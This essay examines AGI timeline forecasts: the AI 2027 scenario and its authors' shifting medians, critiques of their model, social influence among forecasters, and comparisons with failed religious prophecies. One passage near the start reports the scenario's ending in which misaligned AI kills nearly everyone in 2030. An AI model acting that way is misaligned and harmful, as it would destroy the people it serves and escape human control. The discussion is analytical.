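According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked millions of dollars in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. His main co-authors were Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean wrote the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

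In the scenario, AI systems become good enough at programming in early 2027 to speed up AI research. The improved systems do better research, which improves them again, and within about a year they far surpass people at every cognitive task. In one ending the companies keep racing, and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months and keep control.

Lifland explained Kokotajlo's reasoning in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). In 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require a system to notice its mistakes and change its approach. Developers had done little training on such tasks, so he thought a few orders of magnitude more training might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that would still be difficult after 2027 if current trends continued.

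### What the authors expected when it appeared

By the time *AI 2027* came out, none of its authors had a median forecast of 2027. Kokotajlo's had moved to 2028 that February, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander wrote that the rest of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a four in five chance of going more slowly.

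They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying". Lifland gave AXRP the same explanation, adding that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median if they also give some probability to much later dates, as happened in Shane Legg's forecasts.

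Alexander's announcement was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but probably few readers saw that, and the title had no such qualification. Lifland admitted that the name helped draw more attention to the date than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good because many people learned that AGI could come soon, but some fixated on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

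In *My AI predictions for 2027*, one critic looked forward to drinking eggnog at Christmas 2027 and gloating about having been right. One of the scenario's authors replied that they all agreed with him if he was only saying AGI would arrive after 2027.

### How far it travelled

About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and video versions have had millions of views. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario. On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, as the AI Futures Project announced on its blog.

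These facts show how much attention *AI 2027* received, not how many people agreed with it. Nearly all the leaders and researchers who answered the February 2026 survey must have known about it, and their median forecast was still 2033. The year 2027 has become a focal date mostly in the sense that people argue about it.

The team's next essay, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The year in its title is a target, like Dmitry Itskov's 2045, but readers could mistake it for a forecast.

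### A curve that reaches infinity

The scenario came with a statistical model, and critics soon found problems in it. The model relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, the figure was about 14 hours, up from perhaps two hours a year earlier.

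If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Lifland also considered a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite within a limited time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, this happens after 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. At 95 per cent it takes 80 months, and at 99 per cent more than 33 years.

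The date therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well. In the original model, Lifland gave the superexponential curve a 45 per cent chance, the exponential one 45 per cent and something slower 10 per cent. In a later model he raised the superexponential chance to about 90 per cent. His main argument was that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, and an exponential curve never reaches that point.

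This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend, but it doesn't show when. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the method. He had relied partly on his intuition that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. To avoid steering the result, he wrote down his judgements before he knew what date they implied.

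A programmer named Peter Johnson pointed out some early problems, and a pseudonymous critic called titotal published a long critique. In response, the authors conceded that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not represent the model's typical path, and they dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. But they rejected titotal's broader claim that such models weren't worth making, and maintained that theirs was the "least bad" one available.

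Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on rough models. That objection applies even to a model with accurate error bars if readers remember only the year. The two versions of Lifland's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman programmer, but Lifland himself estimated 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something.

### Later, then earlier again

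The table tracks the two main authors' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Some of the early entries used other definitions. The authors said their medians had moved earlier by a year and a half, and the April 2026 dates were calculated by subtracting that amount.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for change |
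|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland cited faster progress and Cotra's revision |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Their first timelines model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; a talk with a colleague |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model |
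| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Fast progress in programming |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Slightly earlier | New methods of estimation |

In January 2026, newspapers reported the move to later dates. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* gave 2030 as the new date. Lifland and colleagues complained that four newspapers had compared the year previously given as most likely with the new model's central estimate, and had implied that results based on Lifland's assumptions, which the project's website displayed by default, were Kokotajlo's view.

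The complaint is fair, though the authors admitted that they hadn't published their old medians or new most likely years very prominently. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. A reader who thought he had moved from 2027 to 2030 would have misunderstood his predictions but been nearly right about the size of the change. In the comments on a copy of the post, Lifland and colleagues said they had written to each publication and that only one had replied, denying any mistake.

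The dates then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's newer results and the success of programming agents, one of which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

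That April, John Clark gave the Extropians the same two dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030, as the range for "the Singularity", so he had probably mistaken the Automated Coder for the Singularity, a much later milestone.

The most recent forecasts date from 16 August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the authors added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and its simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that:

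- AI currently doubles programmers' speed;
- the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months;
- the Automated Coder arrives when programmers work twenty times as fast.

The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so it reaches 19 in about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would move the date to late 2027. But the present speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put it at about four times, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study that it thought understated the effect.

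All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the numbers for every method and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the result of the simple speed-up calculation before he set his numbers for the fuller version. Forecasters could also anchor on their own earlier dates in this way.

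By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was November 2028, and he gave AGI a 23 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, according to a reader who checked the detailed forecasts and commented on the AI Futures Project's blog. His median had moved more than two years later and then two years earlier, which left it within months of where it had been when *AI 2027* appeared. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, give a similar date, the end of 2028, as his median for the full automation of AI research.

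The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. The earlier dates lacked this condition or left it unclear. The condition makes the forecast more useful to people deciding whether to slow AI down, but harder to score. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030 and governments have imposed limits, the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met.

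Dates also keep circulating after forecasters have changed their forecasts. AXRP recorded its interview with Lifland months before publishing it in August 2026, so listeners heard medians of about 2030 and 2035 that both men had already abandoned.

### Criticism from inside the community

In a 2019 essay called "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, who later collected the predictions for 2025, argued that claims of imminent AGI attract money and talent, so people in the field have reasons to make them and few reasons to question them. Scott Alexander replied that businesses probably were too optimistic, but that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. He also objected to the word "scam" for what might be ordinary unconscious bias.

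Alexander's reply only partly answers her, since nonprofits also raise money, and urgency helps them do it. But AI has advanced faster since 2019 than most forecasters expected. Whatever their motives, people who predicted early dates in 2019 look better now than those who dismissed such dates.

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that the community gave too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI, given his record. That record included failed early dates for the singularity, which Yudkowsky had disowned long before. Garfinkel's argument was mainly about risk, but beliefs about risk and timing are hard to separate, because someone who trusts Yudkowsky that AI will probably kill everyone is likely to adopt his sense of urgency too.

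In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complained that people discuss dates because it feels like a game with a right answer. She thought a good plan shouldn't depend on every small revision to those dates. Her criticism would apply even if everyone had arrived at their date independently and was correct.

### The case for shared evidence

People who look at the same facts should reach similar conclusions, even if they never speak. The best evidence that this happened comes from AI researchers outside the community, whose combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Lifland's median for AGI moved 12 years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024. Few of the thousands of researchers can have been following Lifland, but nearly all had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4.

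That comparison explains the direction of the change better than it explains the dates themselves. The people surveyed in February 2026 still expected AGI more than a decade earlier than most surveyed AI researchers had. They might know more about AGI, or they might have joined the field because they already expected it soon. Lifland suspected the second explanation in 2021 and chose a later date to allow for it.

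Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Their early dates were therefore connected to other beliefs that could soon be tested, which might not be so if they had chosen the dates only because they were fashionable. However, someone could copy a whole outlook from a friend as easily as they could copy a date.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, share a model, an office culture and almost all their evidence, yet in April 2026 their medians for AGI were still about four years apart. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed part of the difference to "vibes". The biggest measurable cause was their estimates of how quickly AI learns to choose promising research, which Kokotajlo put at 3.0 on the model's scale and Lifland at 2.1. One reader complained that two close colleagues ought to have persuaded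 each other by now.

Members of the community have habits that make a cascade harder to sustain. They publish probability distributions, place bets, and revise their dates in public with reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) looked at the expectations of other experts and prediction markets in *AI Futures Model*, but made their own forecast because they believed most experts hadn't thought deeply about the question. Community members also disagree openly with powerful sources of dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will have clearly refuted the company's forecast by the middle of 2027.

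But these public revisions also contain direct evidence of social influence. Lifland wrote that his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. In 2026, he assumed a slower rate of improvement for AI programming tools, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025.

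Most of that gap closed because Lifland moved his date earlier. He cited real benchmark results that he had predicted wrongly, so the evidence probably influenced him more than the people around him did. Still, he couldn't fully remember why he made two of the changes. Even a careful forecaster who keeps records can't always separate evidence from social influence in his own case, and a survey that asks people once whom they trust won't do much better.

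### What data would settle it

The simplest experiment would be to show Kokotajlo's median to half the respondents in the next LessWrong survey before asking for their own. If the two halves gave different dates, seeing his number would have caused the difference. The organisers could repeat the experiment with the same median attributed to an invented forecaster, to see how much of the effect came from the number and how much from Kokotajlo's name.

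An experiment of this kind would measure anchoring and deference at only one moment, so finding a cascade requires following the same people over time. Newcomers could record their predicted date for AGI when they arrive, before they have read anyone else's, and again a year later, along with a list of the forecasts they had seen. If their first answers varied widely and their later ones gathered around a few well-known years, without much news about AI in between, the more likely cause would be the influence of other people's forecasts. Shared evidence would be a more likely explanation if the dates given by people outside the community moved just as far.

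Timing could also help show who relies on whose forecasts. A new AI model is news to everyone, so leaders and followers should react at the same time. But correcting a mistake in a forecaster's spreadsheet changes his date without revealing anything new about AI. When corrections to the *AI 2027* model in July 2025 pushed Lifland's date later, people who had relied on the model should have moved theirs later too, while those with independent reasons should have kept theirs. Nobody seems to have collected the dates needed to check.

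Even that test would have been flawed, because these forecasters nearly always publish their reasons with a revision, and a reader who follows them may have found the reasons convincing.

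## Whether AGI dates resemble religious prophecy

Critics often call AGI forecasts a kind of prophecy, and a few scholars of religion have developed the comparison in detail. If the comparison is right, people may believe in a year such as 2029 for reasons that have little to do with computers, and they may not change their minds if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

### What the scholars studied

The historian David Noble made the broadest case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He used the writings of monks, early scientists and engineers to trace a Christian hope that the useful arts could restore the perfection Adam lost. He followed it from medieval monasteries to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI. He wrote about why people build technology and said little about how anyone chooses a year.

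*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci found that both describe alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in there. The main modern authors he discusses, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, complain that brains learn slowly and die, and they look forward to a world of computation in which uploaded minds live on in machines.

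The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, a bestselling Christian author on the end times. Both men divide the future into stages, though Cole-Turner thought their views "profoundly different in important ways".

In 2016 the anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork at a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain with about sixty people, most of them young men. One speaker told them that technology should phase out suffering. In a discussion group, Singler suggested that the members' search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded religious, and they strongly denied it.

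She also read the forum LessWrong, without taking part, and studied its reaction to "Roko's basilisk", a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes anyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Some members compared it with the hell they had heard about at Sunday school, although 84 per cent of those who answered a question about religion in the site's 2016 survey had no religious views. Singler concluded that both the hope at the conference and the fear on the forum came from anxiety about the present.

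These studies show that some people who write about AI use religious patterns, but they can't show how common this is among forecasters. Moravec and Kurzweil both promise a way to avoid death, so anyone who starts with their books will find the theme of immortality. Singler's two cases also had little to do with dates.

### Four likenesses

The comparison between AGI dates and religious prophecy usually rests on four features: an imminent transformation, victory over death, a trusted interpreter, and dates that are recalculated when they fail. Each can be checked against the record of AGI forecasts.

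The comparison to prophecies of a transformation close at hand fits Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and several company leaders, but not most surveys, whose median dates have usually been decades away. Many forecasters also expect AGI without expecting it to change the world completely.

Kurzweil also fits the religious theme of **victory over death**, and so does FM-2030, who took his name from a year when he hoped people would be able to live indefinitely. But in the largest collection of predictions, the dates didn't cluster near the end of the forecasters' own lives, as they should if a wish to escape death generally produced them.

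Rationalists defer to a few well-known forecasters, much as religious believers defer to a trusted interpreter of prophecy. However, outsiders have found mistakes in those forecasters' models, and the forecasters have corrected some of them. Nobody could check Dorothy Martin's 1954 flood prediction in that way, because she said that aliens had told her about it. Predictions worked out from the Bible are more like AGI forecasts, since anyone with a copy can redo the sums, but the Bible can't supply new data that might prove the method wrong.

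Jehovah's Witnesses are the usual religious example of recalculated dates. In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) identified four periods in their thinking about the last days, including a new chronological system in 1935. He also argued that the organisation does not regard prophecy as a prediction that can simply fail.

AGI forecasters recalculate too, but they have moved their dates earlier as well as later. For example, the AI researchers' combined date moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A group that was only trying to rescue a failed prophecy would have had no reason to move its date earlier.

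Kurzweil has never recalculated his 2029 date, although the hardware schedule behind it has slipped by several years. That makes it look more like doctrine than a date that is revised every few months does.

### What happened to Dorothy Martin's group

The best-known theory about failed dates comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

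Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her committed followers kept their faith and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. Persuading other people makes the belief easier to keep.

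In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the UFO magazines of the time to argue that the central claims were false. Members had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, published her warning in a magazine in September 1954 and announced a book of her teachings. Before the deadline, he and others told visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved and that they were among them. Riecken's own notes from 18 December mention "a great deal of proselytizing".

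The psychologists also treated similar events differently in the book. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the psychologists placed this in a period of little recruitment. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the psychologists presented this as an example of the group's efforts to convert people. On Christmas Day, when recruiting should have been at its highest according to their theory, one of their observers wrote that he could see none.

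The researchers influenced the group as well. Martin believed that Riecken had special spiritual status, and he encouraged her. On the night of the failure, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and said his doubts were gone. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that researchers and paid observers made up a third of the members.

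Kelly is less convincing when he writes that Martin recanted. She told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", although she had repeatedly sent her followers into the garden to meet the saucers. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks abandon the original prophecy without admitting a mistake, which is roughly what a theory of rationalisation would predict. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs had deepened after the failure, and that flaws in the study weakened the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seemed to think.

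In a typical test of cognitive dissonance theory, people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their minds more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that a large repeat of this experiment in 2024 found no such effect of choice. This weakens one standard test of the theory, but it doesn't show that people never rationalise.

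Rationalists had a stake in the dispute because Eliezer Yudkowsky had relied on the 1956 book in an essay about how groups become more extreme when their doubters leave. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter noted that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues acted like the believers they described, making a bold prediction, seeing it fail and then seeking converts to their theory.

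### What is left for AGI dates

The 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails* is no longer a sound basis for predicting that transhumanists will try harder to win converts if 2029 passes without AGI. Researchers who later followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through failed predictions had already found no such increase in effort, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses had found that failed dates harmed recruitment.

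It is also unclear how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argued that they usually dissolve, and that scholars had missed this because surviving groups are easier to study. Catalogues of failed AI forecasts have the opposite bias because they include only the failures.

He found that groups do better if they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations. Forecasts based on public data about computing have that kind of support. The communities that discuss AGI also have many other interests, and their members disagree about the year, so they would probably survive a missed 2029 even if belief in that date collapsed. The 1956 study still suggests a useful test, measuring how hard people promote a date before and after it fails. Nobody seems to have done this for AGI.

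### When the year arrives

Forecasters' responses to their own missed dates are easier to observe. The table gives one example of each, next to a religious case.

| Response | Technology forecaster | Religious group |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Elon Musk, on his 2020 forecast that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by mid-2025 | Martin's followers later published 24 volumes of teachings that never defend or describe the flood prediction |
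| Redefinition | Kurzweil, on his forecast that computers would "disappear" by 2010 | Laughead suggested that spirits had been lifted instead of bodies |
| Postponement | Kurzweil moved his date for rapidly lengthening lifespans from about 2011 to 2029 | William Miller's followers moved Christ's return from spring to October 1844 |
| Published correction | The main authors of *AI 2027* revised their dates and explained the errors | Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour |

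Silence is the hardest to establish. Musk has made new forecasts since 2020 and doesn't seem to have revisited that one, but he speaks publicly so often that a short admission could easily be missed.

Neither of Kurzweil's entries concerns AGI, and he has denied redefining his AGI date. *AI 2027* made its corrections before 2027 arrived, which is easier than admitting a failure afterwards. It also gave numbers that others could check, whereas Martin withdrew her claim to know the date without explaining how she had got it wrong.

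A forecaster who gives a probability has another defense if the prediction fails. If 2029 comes without AGI, Shane Legg can fairly point out that he gave only even odds, unlike a prophet who promised a flood on a certain day. That defense would become an excuse only if Legg used it for a long series of forecasts that all failed.

### Replies to the comparison

A claim can sound religious and still be true. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, all of whom warn of catastrophe. It raises the concern that religious narratives have led the philosopher Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger of AI relative to climate change. But the inclusion of climate scientists shows why people have to judge a warning by the measurements rather than by its form.

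The comparison can still affect how far to trust a forecaster's word. If someone would announce that AGI was near regardless of the state of the technology, the announcement is not evidence of when it will come. But the calculation behind it might be sound, and a listener could check that separately.

Another reply is that anyone who names a year risks being proved wrong. At Singler's conference, one speaker was pleased to have won a bet about when a computer would beat a champion at the board game Go. Vaguer ideas of the singularity avoid that risk. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* distinguishes a singularity that arrives at a particular date from a horizon of prediction that moves as people approach it, which no missed date could disprove.

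Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, so a reader of Marcus's newsletter was unfair to object that his forecast offers no signs to check before the final date and to call it "a kind of 'messianic' prediction". A better objection is that Kurzweil never said which failures on those lists would make him change 2029. Naming a date doesn't by itself make a forecast scientific, since Martin named an exact day too.

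The objection that many forecasters dread AGI is stronger against Geraci's version of the comparison. His *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from a later book, describes apocalyptic believers as "fundamentally optimistic" because they expect a better world after this one ends. He would call a story that stops at the destruction "eschatological" instead. By that standard, a forecaster who expects AI to kill everyone is not an apocalyptic believer.

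Other writers use the word more loosely. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* applies it to the scenario in which a superintelligence outwits people and destroys them. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* finds an old religious split behind the current AI debate, between people who fear the promised climax and people impatient to bring it about. If hope and dread both count as signs of religion, the comparison fits nearly everyone who expects AI to change the world, which makes it less informative.

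Some critics doubt that the dread is sincere. Religion News Service quotes the argument that talk of danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment or research money. That could apply to the head of an AI company, but it applies poorly to Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked millions of dollars in OpenAI shares to keep his freedom to criticise the company. People who dread AGI are less likely to predict an early date out of wishful thinking, although they can copy one another's dates as easily as hopeful people can.

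### A date as a target

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, offers a different account, which focuses on what a forecast causes people to do, whether or not they take it on faith. In the 1990s the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers promise a result to get money, funders and competitors begin to plan around it, and the engineers then have to deliver it.

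Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later changed the interval to two years. Chip companies began to use the trend as a schedule. Sarma and colleagues recount in their RAND study that the American industry used it as a baseline for shared technology roadmaps, and that this helped companies, investors and governments plan research together. A firm that fell behind the trend expected its rivals to keep up with it. Moore said that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once people accept it.

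Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on the falling price of computing, so they were partly extrapolating a target the industry had set. This helps explain why their forecasts of computing prices did fairly well, but they had no comparable schedule for software.

AGI would be a much worse target than the next generation of chips. Chip makers could measure each small step and knew within a couple of years whether they had achieved it. AI companies don't agree on what AGI is, and nobody can divide the remaining work into steps of known size. Investors also can't make a machine intelligent just by expecting it to be, whereas depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

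Even a forecast that speeds up AGI may still be wrong. Suppose that without any forecasts AGI would arrive in 2040, and that each year by which a shared forecast is earlier brings in enough money to save *k* years of work:

arrival = 2040 − *k* × (2040 − forecast).

If *k* is 0.4 and everyone expects AGI in 2030, it arrives in 2036 instead of 2040. The forecast has a large effect but is still six years too early. It could be self-fulfilling only if *k* were 1, so that each year of optimism shortened the work by a full year. These numbers are invented, but they show why missed dates don't prove that the forecasts had no influence.

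A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it. For example, a warning of AGI by 2030 might persuade governments to impose limits that delay it until 2035. A late date might have the reverse effect, if companies and governments relax and something arrives before they are ready. Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts could slow development by discouraging investment. They recommend that forecasters say how a date would change under different policies. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland partly do this, since their latest dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

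### Have AGI dates brought AGI closer?

Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts "drive funding, attract talent, and signal regulatory urgency". This is plausible, but they don't measure any of these effects for AGI. Geraci similarly argues that apocalyptic ideas about AI have influenced government research funding.

The clearest individual case is Legg, who read Kurzweil's 1999 book and later co-founded DeepMind. The forecast seems to have affected his career and, through it, the development of AI. But Kurzweil's argument about computing power persuaded Legg more than the predicted year did, and he might well have gone into AI anyway.

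Hedge-fund managers attended the 2009 Singularity Summit and JD Vance read *AI 2027*, which shows that investors and politicians have taken an interest in AGI predictions. Neither example shows that anyone spent money or changed a policy because of a particular predicted year.

The timing of investment suggests that dates alone do not attract money. Companies began to spend heavily on large neural networks after those networks had started to produce good results, and by then Kurzweil had been predicting 2029 for more than a decade. ChatGPT then led many people to invest more and to expect AGI sooner, so the two changes would have appeared together even if no investor had read a forecast.

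Better evidence would come from investment memos, grant applications and board minutes, which might show whether people chose a larger sum or an earlier deadline because they expected AGI by a certain year. But companies keep most of these documents private, and someone could add a year to a pitch after making the decision for other reasons.

If forecasts do attract money, forecasters have to be careful about treating that money as evidence. Sarma and colleagues list capital investment among the most robust signals of where AGI timelines are heading because it reflects what the industry believes, but some of that belief may come from the forecasts. A forecaster who moves her date earlier because companies are spending more could partly be responding to her own earlier prediction.
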